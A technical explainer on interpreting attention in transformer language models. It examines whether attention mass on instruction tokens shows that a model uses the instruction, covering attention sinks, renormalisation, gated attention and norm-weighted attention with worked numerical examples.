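# Attention sinks and value norms in judging whether attention heads use an instruction

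## What a head's attention to an instruction is taken to show

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most of these models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. At each token, the model computes how much to draw on every token up to that point, as shares that add up to one. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print these shares, so researchers who want to know whether a model is using an instruction in its prompt often add up the shares that fall on the instruction's words. They take a large total as a sign that the instruction is steering the answer, and a small total as a sign that it is not.

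This reading is natural and may often be right, but it relies on several assumptions that attention shares alone cannot confirm. A share of attention is an intermediate quantity in the calculation of the answer, and finding the assumptions requires going through that calculation.

### How an instruction reaches the model

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Software first applies a chat template, a formatting rule that joins the messages and puts marker tokens around them to show whose turn it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, lists three common roles: the user, the assistant (the model itself) and the system, whose message usually comes first and describes how the model should act. In the page's example, the system message is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style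 of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The attention mechanism processes an instruction like any other run of tokens. Only the markers, and the training that gave them their effect, set it apart. The markers differ between models, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model.

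Each token in the model has a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token, and each layer adds something to it. A layer contains several attention heads, which work side by side, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but lets layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

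### One head, step by step

Take a single head and the token at position i. Write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j, after the normalisation that precedes the head. The head multiplies these vectors by three matrices that it learned in training, and so obtains a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token up to and including it:

q_i = x_i W_Q,  k_j = x_j W_K,  v_j = x_j W_V

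The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for the match between the two tokens. The head divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors as lists of numbers, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_n≤i exp(q_i · k_n / √d)

The attention weights of one head at one position each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 3, the first token's weight drops to about 0.24, although its own score has not changed.

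The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions. A further matrix, the output matrix W_O, converts the sum into a vector of the residual stream's size, and the head adds that vector to the stream at position i. Because matrix multiplication is linear, applying W_O to each value vector before the summation gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to write the output of a head as a weighted sum with one term per token:

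o_i = Σ_j≤i α_ij (v_j W_O)

The vector in brackets is the projected value vector. It is what token j would add to the residual stream if it had all of the head's attention.

In the formula, queries and keys determine the attention weights α_ij, and so which tokens the head reads from. W_V and W_O determine what the head extracts from those tokens and the form in which it arrives. Elhage and colleagues' main observation about heads is that the choice of source tokens is completely separable from the choice of what to move. Two heads could therefore have identical attention weights over the pirate instruction, and look the same in a plot of those weights, while one writes "pirate style" into the stream and the other writes only "a system message came first".

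### Instruction attention mass

The instruction attention mass of a head is the sum of its attention weights over the tokens of the instruction. With S for the set of those tokens, the mass at position i is

m_i = Σ_j∈S α_ij

which again lies between 0 and 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, compute this sum for the system prompt throughout conversations with LLaMA2-7B, and their plot shows one head, the eleventh in layer 24. They read the sum as the "comparative importance" of the system prompt during generation.

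A single figure for the whole model comes from averaging over its L layers, the H heads in each layer and the T tokens of the answer:

M = (1 / LHT) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_t m_t(l,h)

Such an average can hide large differences between heads. In a layer of 32 heads, a mean mass of 0.03 may come from 32 heads that each give the instruction 0.03, or from one head that gives it 0.96 and 31 that give it nothing. The mass also depends on the length of the context. A head that spread its attention evenly would give a 20-token instruction a mass of 0.10 in a context of 200 tokens and 0.01 in a context of 2,000, even though it treated the instruction the same way in both.

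Some studies report the mean attention per token instead of the sum. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to identify the constraints in a prompt. They average the attention weights over heads, take the mean over the constraint tokens, and then average over layers and answer steps. The sum and the mean can rank instructions in opposite orders. For example, a five-token instruction with a mass of 0.10 gets 0.02 per token, while a fifty-token instruction with a mass of 0.20 gets 0.004.

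The attention mass also depends on which tokens are counted in S. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and text, counts only tokens that overlap the wording of the task instruction or of a later correction. It leaves out the words of the prompt template, the special marker tokens and the full stop between the two texts. A study that counted the markers as part of the instruction could get quite different masses from the same model.

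Attention may also be spread unevenly within an instruction. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which examines several ways of adapting a model through its prompt, includes an automatically optimised instruction of about 1,850 tokens. In the three layers shown, most of the attention to this instruction went to the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format. The criteria for choosing labels, which came between them, received little. A high total for the instruction would therefore not show whether the model had used those criteria.

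### What counts as using an instruction

Here, a model uses an instruction if its output follows the instruction and would not do so if the instruction were removed or changed. For example, Li, Liu and colleagues test the system prompt "Always reply in French" by asking in English what to do in London as a tourist and scoring the reply with a language detector. If the model answers in French with the instruction and in English without it, it has used the instruction.

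A model can follow an instruction without using it. If the tourist had asked in French, the model would probably have replied in French anyway, so the instruction might have made no difference. A model told to write at least 400 words has used the instruction if it writes 350 where it would otherwise have written 200, even though it has not complied. An effect of the wrong kind does not count as use. If a ban on commas makes the answers shorter but leaves the commas in, the model has not used the ban, although the ban has influenced the output.

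The definition doesn't specify which prompt to compare the original with. Deleting "Always reply in French" shortens the prompt and removes the system message entirely. Replacing "French" with "German" keeps nearly everything else the same, so it isolates the choice of language. Both comparisons are valid, but they can give different answers, so researchers should report which one they used.

Long answers add a complication because a model reads its own earlier output. Once it has written two paragraphs in French, those paragraphs are themselves a strong reason to continue in French. To account for this, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) places the same fixed text after two different prompts and measures how much the model's internal states still differ. Any remaining difference must come from the prompt. This test is stricter than asking whether the whole answer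 would have changed, because an instruction could fail it at the 200th token and still be the reason the first 199 are in French. The test also measures any influence the prompt has, whether or not it pushes the model toward following the instruction.

### The inference and its five premises

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, remark that analysts often implicitly treat large attention mass as evidence of functional importance. Analysts just as often treat low attention as evidence of little functional importance. Li, Yu and colleagues, who compare answers with and without written-out reasoning beforehand, infer a "diminished awareness" of the constraints from lower attention to them, though they also say more cautiously that the shift might explain part of the failures. Li, Liu and colleagues say they observed only that attention to the system prompt and adherence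 to it declined together.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes steering methods that build on the same idea by raising the attention on instruction tokens to make models follow instructions better. These methods can work, which shows that attention is one way an instruction affects a model's output. But this does not mean that one can infer whether a head uses an instruction from the attention weights of an unsteered model.

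To get from "this head has a high instruction attention mass" to "the model is using the instruction", one needs all of the following.

1. The share reflects selection by content. The head gives weight to the instruction's tokens because what they contain matches the query at the current token. Weight could also land on them because of where they stand. The weights have to sum to 1 even when a head has nothing to fetch, and some tokens, known as attention sinks, collect very large shares out of proportion to their meaning.

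2. Equal shares carry equal amounts. In the formula for o_i each weight multiplies a projected value vector, and these vectors differ in length. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 6 adds one of length 0.6. As Kobayashi and colleagues point out, anyone who ranks tokens by attention weight alone assumes that such differences do not matter; their own measure multiplies the weight by the length.

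3. The amounts do not cancel. What the tokens add are vectors, with directions as well as lengths. If two instruction tokens add vectors that point opposite ways, the instruction has a high mass and next to no net effect on the head's output. Tokens outside the instruction can also oppose it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone accordingly treat direction as a third factor beside weight and length.

4. What the head writes affects the answer. The head's output joins a residual stream to which every other head and every feed-forward layer also adds. Later layers may not read the part of the stream in which this head writes, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components delete what earlier ones have written. For the model to be using the instruction, the head's output has to shift the scores of the next tokens, and shift them the way the instruction asks.

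5. The instruction's information still sits at the instruction's own tokens. After the first layer, a token's residual stream can hold information about other tokens. The content of the instruction may have moved to a marker, to the user's question or to the answer so far, and a head that reads it there adds nothing to the instruction attention mass.

The last premise is easy to overlook because attention plots label positions with words, and readers can mistake the vector at a position for the word printed under it. Xiang calls this detour "relay", meaning that a token attends to later tokens that already carry information from the prompt instead of attending to the prompt directly. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes a similar case for two text-to-image models, in which the content-free tokens of the chat template come to hold the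 meaning of the prompt. Image generators may not be a good guide to chat models here, but both use the same sort of template tokens.

Inferring from high attention mass that the instruction is used depends most on premises 1 to 4. Inferring neglect from low mass depends on premise 5, because the model may have picked up the instruction elsewhere, and on premise 2, because a small weight on a long value vector can still produce a large contribution.

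### Tests that go beyond the weights

Researchers check interpretations of attention against the model's output in four main ways. Gradient attribution scores a token by how sensitive the output is to a small change in that token's representation. Ablation removes part of the computation, such as a head or a token's value vector, or replaces it with zeros or an average, and measures how the output changes. Attention knockout is an ablation that stops chosen tokens from attending to certain other tokens. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) does this by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see which behaviour transfers with it.

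These methods test different things. A knockout tests "where information must travel" (*Deneb-Vritra*, 2026). To test whether one marker token reads the instruction, that study blocks the token's attention to the question in every head, across either four consecutive layers or all layers. As a control, it blocks other connections in the same layers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying a state from a normal run into an altered one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They add that copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the original state was necessary, and that neither result implies the other.

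*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* presents its attention profiles as descriptive and uses masking to test whether accuracy depends on the prompts, which are made of trained vectors instead of words. When the experimenters blocked access to these prompts, accuracy fell back to the level of the unadapted model.

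## Attention sinks and the share left for the instruction

The first premise was that a head gives weight to an instruction's tokens because of what they contain. In most large language models at least one token is an exception, usually the first token of the prompt. Qiu and colleagues measured a model with 15 billion parameters and found that its heads gave the first token 46.7% of their attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, quote these figures and note that the first token is normally a marker with no meaning of its own. An analyst who counts that token as part of the instruction would therefore attribute nearly half of all attention to the instruction because of a token that isn't normally part of its content. Leaving the token out means that the instruction and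 the rest of the prompt share only the remaining half or so.

### What counts as a sink

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, stresses that a token is an attention sink only if it receives a very large share of attention and its meaning doesn't justify that share. If a head puts 70% of its weight on the word "French" while the model is choosing the language of its reply, "French" is not a sink, because the word is relevant to that choice.

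The survey's formal criterion covers only the numerical half. For a sequence of L tokens, it adds up the weight that token j receives from all positions and compares this total with the average total per token:

Σ_i α_ij > τ · μ,  where μ = (1/L) Σ_k Σ_i α_ik

The threshold τ is large, and one study in the survey sets it to 1,000. The attention weights at each position sum to 1, so they total L across L positions, and μ always equals 1. A token therefore counts as a sink if it receives more than τ in total. No token can receive more than L, so when τ is 1,000, a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink, however uneven its attention is.

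The criterion also favours early tokens even without sinks, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last one. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L, or about 7.5 when L is 1,000.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, correct for this by averaging only over positions that can attend to the token. They use sequences of 64 tokens and count a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. By this measure, 92.5% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B have a sink, as do 97.5% in Mistral-7B and 99.0% in LLaMA3-8B. For the chat versions, which people give instructions to, the figures are 92.9%, 88.3% and 98.9%. Gu and colleagues admit that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

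These are percentages of heads, not of attention. A model in which 99% of heads have a sink might give the first token 40% of its attention or 90%. The survey's figure for LLaMA and similar models is also a percentage of heads, with the first token often getting the highest weight in 98% of them.

### Where sinks sit

Most sinks are on the first token, but Su and colleagues also list as sinks strong delimiters, such as full stops and newlines, and words that carry little meaning. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first two layers attend mainly to nearby tokens, and attention concentrates on the first token in the layers after them.

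The first token acts as a sink because of its position. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a sequence in seven models, and at least 98% of them developed massive activations. These are a few values in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than normal, and they usually accompany sinks. The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B sequences of random tokens and still found a sink in 91% of heads.

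Training can change where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on text with one fixed token always in second or third place, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. Anyone who studies a new model therefore has to find its sinks rather than assume where they are.

In a chat prompt, the system message usually comes first, so the main sink sits just before the instruction or on its opening tokens. Many models put a special start marker at the beginning of the prompt. Qwen3-4B doesn't, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, and its massive activations appear on whatever token the input begins with. A sink may also form on the full stop or newline at the end of an instruction.

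### Why heads need somewhere to put their attention

The usual explanation for attention sinks starts with softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to it. For example, a head that attends to opening brackets must still distribute its full weight in a sentence without any. Spreading that weight over ordinary words would add irrelevant information to the residual stream. Putting it on the sink adds less to the stream, because the sink's value vector is usually short.

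Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models of about 60 million parameters without the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight separately. The proportion of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled its outputs to sum to 1, the proportion rose to 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unscaled sigmoid reduced the proportion from 45.1% to 2.5% but made predictions slightly worse.

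Rizwan and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They trained a softmax model with about a million parameters to find a value hidden in a sequence. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the model also had to predict the next token at every position, but only 4.9% when it just had to give the final answer. The model found the value about as often in both cases. This fits the explanation, since the second version needed to produce useful output at far fewer positions. However, models this small are weak evidence about large ones.

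So the constraint on the weights seems to create the need for a sink, but it doesn't explain how one token becomes the sink or what else a sink is useful for. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it scores highly whatever the query is about. They then gave each head in a small model a learned extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. 73.3% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they gave the extra key a very long value vector, almost no heads had a sink on it, and the sink returned to the first token in 11% or 26% of heads, depending on the vector's direction. Evidently, a sink requires a high-scoring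 key with a short value vector.

Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks limit over-mixing. In a deep model, averaging at each layer can make the tokens' vectors more and more alike, and attention weight on the first token slows this down.

Shi and colleagues conclude that attention sinks are a consequence of massive activations, not an artefact of softmax. In Qwen3-4B, they trace these activations to a single feed-forward network, in the seventh layer. After that layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input, so its key hardly varies, and strong sinks appear in the layers that follow.

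Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue the reverse, that massive activations are a response to sinks. During training, the correction to a token's value vector is a sum over all later positions, weighted by their attention to that token, so a sink accumulates very large corrections. The normalisation step before each attention layer shrinks these corrections in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a model can limit them by making that vector huge. Chen and Yao tested this on models of 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters by scaling down short value vectors, which gave the corrections another way to shrink. The sinks stayed and the massive activations became weaker. Their account leaves open why sinks arise.

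The best evidence for separating these accounts comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. They used Gu and colleagues' measure of sinks. The six models below predict text about equally well.

| Change to the model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
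| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each value | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current token's state | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head with a fixed setting | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The second and third rows show sinks without massive activations of the usual size, and the fourth shows enormous activations with few sinks. These results are hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' claim if they mean it for all transformers, but are compatible with a narrower version. In a standard model, the massive activation may well be what makes the first token's key so distinctive, and a model that can't produce one reaches the same result another way. Shi and colleagues' intervention can't settle the matter, because they blanked out parts of the first token's vector just before attention, which changes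 the key directly.

The fourth row also fits poorly with the over-mixing account. If sinks existed mainly to limit mixing, we would expect a model trained only on predictions with long contexts to keep them, because it has more tokens to mix. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that sinks let a head ignore distant text when only the nearby words matter. In the last two rows, a head almost stops using a sink when a gate can turn down its output according to the situation, while a fixed gate makes little difference. This supports the idea that the sink works as an improvised off switch, although a closed gate would limit mixing too.

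In all of these accounts, a large weight on the first token has little or nothing to do with that token's content. This shared point matters more than their differences when interpreting the attention mass on an instruction.

### Three ways a sink distorts the instruction's mass

Two quantities are enough to describe the problem. Let s be the share of a head's attention that goes to the sink, and r the fraction of the remaining attention that goes to the instruction's other tokens. If the sink lies outside the counted span, the instruction attention mass is

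m = (1 − s) r

and if it lies inside, the mass is

m = s + (1 − s) r

The fraction r does not depend on the sink's score. All softmax weights share the same denominator, so raising the sink's score shrinks all the other weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

*A sink inside the span inflates the mass.* Suppose a system prompt has 20 tokens, and a head gives the first of them 0.60 and the other 19 a total of 0.08. The mass is 0.68 if all 20 tokens are counted and 0.08 if the first is left out. Most of the 0.68 would probably remain if someone replaced the instruction with unrelated text. If they instead moved the instruction to the end of the prompt, its mass would fall to something like 0.08, and the head would appear to use it less. Delimiters also inflate the mass, though by less. If the instruction's closing full stop takes 0.05 of the 0.08, the words themselves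 have only 0.03. The robot study *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* avoids part of this problem by not counting such tokens.

*A sink outside the span shrinks the mass.* Two heads might each give the instruction 40% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. If their sink shares are 0.20 and 0.90, their instruction masses are 0.32 and 0.04. The instruction may still be the main thing the second head reads apart from the sink, so the low mass is a poor guide to what that head selects. It is a reasonable guide to how little the head takes from the instruction, at least until one considers the lengths of the value vectors.

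*A change in the sink share looks like a change in the instruction's importance.* If r stays at 0.40 while the sink share falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the instruction's mass doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 when the span excludes the sink, but falls from 0.82 to 0.64 when the span includes it. Two analysts who drew the span differently would report opposite trends from the same head, even though its preference between the instruction and the rest of the text had not changed.

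Prompt length is one of many things that can change the sink share. In Rizwan and colleagues' small softmax model, the first token's share fell from 0.316 at 96 tokens to 0.126 at 768. They call this fall mostly arithmetic, because the same total has to cover more positions. Over the same range, its share rose from about 30 times an even split to about 97 times. Li, Liu and colleagues observed that attention to the system prompt declined over the course of a conversation. This could partly be the same kind of effect, if the span they counted includes the first token.

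The proportion of heads with a sink can also change with further training. It rose from 46.0% to 63.3% when Sun and colleagues doubled the training data of their standard model, so two checkpoints of one model may not be comparable. Rizwan and colleagues trained their softmax model three times, changing only the random seed, and the first token's share was 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. With r at 0.40 and the sink outside the span, an instruction's mass would be 0.22 in the first run and 0.36 in the second.

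### Dropping the sink and renormalising

The obvious fix is to exclude the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. For an instruction that doesn't include the sink, this means dividing the instruction's attention mass by 1 − s, which gives r. Because r doesn't depend on how much attention goes to the sink, this removes the distortions above, but it also introduces a new one, as a comparison of two heads shows.

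| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Weight on the instruction | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Weight on everything else | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Instruction's share after the sink is dropped | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Before rescaling, head B gives the instruction almost nine times as much weight as head A. After rescaling, head A appears to specialize in the instruction, but the model multiplies the value vectors by the original weights. If all the value vectors outside the sink had length 1 and those of the instruction's tokens pointed the same way, the instruction would add a vector of length 0.04 through head A and 0.35 through head B. Head A is nearly idle at this position, and rescaling has multiplied its small weight outside the sink by 20.

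Rescaling multiplies noise by the same factor. If 0.01 of weight moves from the instruction to other text, head A's rescaled share drops from 0.80 to 0.60, while head B's drops from 0.50 to 0.49. A large difference in head A's rescaled share between two prompts may therefore come from a tiny shift in its scores.

Averaging the rescaled shares across heads makes the problem worse, because most of the heads can easily be nearly idle. In a layer with 31 heads like A and one like B, the average rescaled share is 0.79, which reflects the idle heads almost entirely. The average original mass is only 0.05, but it is at least an average of weights the model used. Weighting each head's rescaled share r by 1 − s, the attention left after the sink, would just give back the original mass, (1 − s) r.

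Dropping every token above some attention weight would also drop "French" from a head that is using it, because weight alone doesn't distinguish a sink from a token the head uses. A fixed list of tokens to drop, such as the first token and all punctuation, is safer, but a list that suits one model may miss the sinks of another.

The rescaled share is a legitimate measure of what fraction of the head's attention outside the sink goes to the instruction. It is misleading when presented as the head's overall attention to the instruction. Reporting s, m and r together would avoid this, because readers could then see that a share of 0.80 came from 5% of the attention.

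Another option is to include the sink and compare two prompts. An analyst can measure the attention mass on the instruction, replace the instruction with unrelated text of the same length and punctuation, and subtract the mass on that text. Because the first token attracts attention almost regardless of what it is, the sink's contribution should largely cancel. It won't cancel exactly, because different text also changes the queries and keys of every later token, but the difference is much more likely than the raw mass to reflect the instruction's content.

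### Models that move the sink or remove it

The discussion so far assumes standard softmax attention. Several recent models give their heads another way to be idle, which changes how to interpret the attention mass on an instruction.

One approach is to add a learned sink logit, a number b that takes part in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token:

α_ij = exp(z_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_n≤i exp(z_in))

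Here z_ij is the usual scaled score. Because b has no value vector, its share of the attention adds nothing to the output. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting b to 3 cuts the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.64 goes to b. Gu and colleagues' extra key with a zero value works almost the same way, but its score can vary with the query. Su and colleagues list GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models that use a learned bias to absorb surplus attention.

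In such a model, the weights on the prompt's tokens no longer sum to 1. The first token may look unremarkable, so an analyst who checks only the prompt for sinks may find none, even though the heads can be just as idle as before. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the proportion of heads with a sink was 18.2% without the extra key and 73.3% with it. Software that rescales the visible weights to sum to 1 before plotting them would make the repair described above without the analyst knowing.

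Gated attention works at a later point. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, write the gate for one head as

ỹ_i = G_i ⊙ y_i,  G_i = σ(x_i W_g)

where y_i is the head's weighted sum of value vectors, x_i is the current token's state, W_g is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. The symbol ⊙ means that the gate multiplies each number in y_i separately, by a factor between 0 and 1. If all the factors are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. Kim and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues' finding that such a gate reduced the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next uses it in production.

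The weights in a gated model aren't comparable with those in an ordinary model, even though both sum to 1. Suppose that r is 0.40 in both, and take the two shares that Qiu and colleagues measured for the first token. The instruction's mass is then 0.21 in the ordinary model and 0.38 in the gated one. It is nearly twice as large in the gated model only because the heads there have stopped putting surplus attention on the first token, and some of that surplus now falls on the instruction.

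The gate determines how much of the head's output gets through. Rizwan and colleagues quote an average gate value of 0.116 from Qiu and colleagues' model. If that factor applied evenly, an attention mass of 0.38 would have the same effect as an ungated mass of about 0.04. A nearly idle head in a gated model therefore looks much like head A after its sink has gone: its weights fall on real tokens and sum to 1, but the head outputs very little.

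Multiplying the mass by the average gate value is only a partial correction, because the gate weakens some parts of the head's output more than others. Kim and colleagues compared the output before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with a billion parameters. They measured how closely each of the main patterns of variation across tokens followed the attention to sink tokens. After adjusting for the overall scale of each feature, they found that patterns closely tied to sinks kept 74% of their strength, while loosely tied patterns kept 94.5%. When they replaced the gate with its average over features, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of the difference disappeared.

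A gated model may still have sinks, depending partly on the type of gate. Qiu and colleagues found that the first token still received 30.1% of attention when all heads shared one gate value. Sun and colleagues found sinks in 31.2% of heads when each token had a single gate, compared with 4.5% when every channel had its own. Training also matters. When Rizwan and colleagues added a gate to their small model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but they call the result inconclusive because the drop was much smaller than the differences between random seeds. Their gates had an average value of 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, so they were open most of the time and the heads had not learned to switch themselves off.

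Some newer models have layers with no softmax weights to add up. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of computing a share for each token. An average instruction attention mass for this model could cover only the other 24 layers, which are gated, and would not include information from the instruction that travels through the linear layers.

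## Weighting attention by the length of the value vector

Comparing tokens by attention weight assumes that their projected value vectors all have the same length. Attention sinks break this second premise because their value vectors are usually short. To correct for this, one can multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this method in 2020, and researchers have since used versions of it on newer models.

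### How the measure works

The measure starts from the head's output as a weighted sum of projected value vectors. In the models that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, each head also adds a constant vector, the bias b_V, to every value vector, so the sum becomes

o_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),  where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here f(x_j) is the projected value vector of token j, with the bias included. The token adds α_ij f(x_j) to the residual stream, and because a weight is never negative, the length of that vector is

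‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Norm-weighted attention equals the distance the head's output would move if f(x_j) were zero and all the attention weights stayed the same.

The products don't sum to 1, so comparing them with attention weights requires dividing each one by their total. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) does this to obtain "norm-aware" weights, which it uses to predict how long people spend reading each word.

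The measure should include the output matrix, W_O, because the head applies it before adding its result to the residual stream. W_O can stretch vectors in some directions and shrink them in others. If it doubles vectors in one direction and shrinks those in another to a tenth, two value vectors of length 1 can have lengths of 2 and 0.1 after projection.

Lengths taken before W_O also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying W_V and b_V by 10 and dividing W_O by 10 makes every value vector ten times as long without changing the model's output, so comparisons between heads are unreliable. Scaling some dimensions of the value vectors more than others, and adjusting W_O to compensate, could even change how the tokens within a head rank by length. Neither change affects lengths taken after W_O.

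Many researchers still measure before W_O, partly because programs store value vectors in that form. *DepthKV* (2026), which saves memory by discarding the stored keys and values of less important tokens, multiplies each token's accumulated attention by the size of its value vector before W_O. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) argues for including W_O and finds that, in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the sizes of the projected vectors rank tokens differently from the attention weights.

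That paper also notes that the projected vectors span a much wider range of values than the weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because weights can't exceed 1 and vector lengths have no such limit. When the two are multiplied, the effect of each on the ranking depends on the ratio between its large and small values. One weight can easily be a thousand times another, so lengths could span a wide absolute range and still affect the ranking less than the weights do.

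### A worked example

Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to a sink, 0.10 to an instruction and 0.20 to the user's question. For simplicity, each is a single token, and their projected value vectors have lengths 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0.

| | Sink | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Length of projected value vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight times length | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
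| Share of raw attention | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Share after dropping the sink | – | 33% | 67% |
| Norm-weighted share | 12% | 18% | 70% |

The raw share of 10% underestimates the instruction's part in what the head adds, because the sink takes most of the weight but adds little. Dropping the sink raises the share to 33%, which is too high because it ignores that the question's value vector is twice as long as the instruction's. The norm-weighted share is about 18%. Dropping the sink as well would raise it only to 20%, so most of the gap between 33% and 18% comes from the length of the question's vector, not from the sink.

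### What the BERT study found

Kobayashi and colleagues first applied their measure to BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words and, unlike a chat model, reads text in both directions. They ran the base version, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. The sequences averaged 122 tokens, and each contained two consecutive paragraphs, with a special token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

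They first checked whether the lengths of the projected value vectors varied enough to matter. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22 across heads, so a typical length was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The vectors entering the layers had an average coefficient of only 0.12, so most of the variation arose in the head itself.

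For some tokens, the 22% spread in vector length was far from random. A random spread of that size would rarely change the ranking of two tokens, because attention weights vary so much. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the starting token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. These tokens received a lot of attention, but their vectors were short where the weights were large, so they contributed little. For all other tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

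This explained why Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that changing the very large weights BERT's heads gave the separator hardly affected the model's predictions. They suspected that heads attended to the separator when they had nothing to fetch, and the separator's short value vectors support that suspicion. The weak effect on predictions in turn supports weighting attention by value length, because it was measured in the model's output rather than calculated inside the head.

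Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation was still 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas. Attention weights were almost uncorrelated with frequency when all tokens were included (0.06) and weakly correlated when those tokens were left out (0.28). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words more through shorter vectors than through lower attention weights.

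### A test with known answers

Translation offers a better test, because people can mark which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model to translate German into English and, for each English word, picked the German word with the highest attention weight or the highest norm-weighted attention. To combine the heads in a layer, they added the attention weights. For norm-weighted attention, they added the weighted vectors and took the length of the sum. They calculated the alignment error rate, which is lower when the chosen pairs agree better with the human ones.

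For the word the model was about to write, the best layer's error rate was 47.7 with attention weights and 41.4 with norm-weighted attention. For the word it had just read, the rates were 29.8 and 25.0. The word-alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. All the results for the translation model are averages over five training runs. Norm-weighted attention also did better in a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four.

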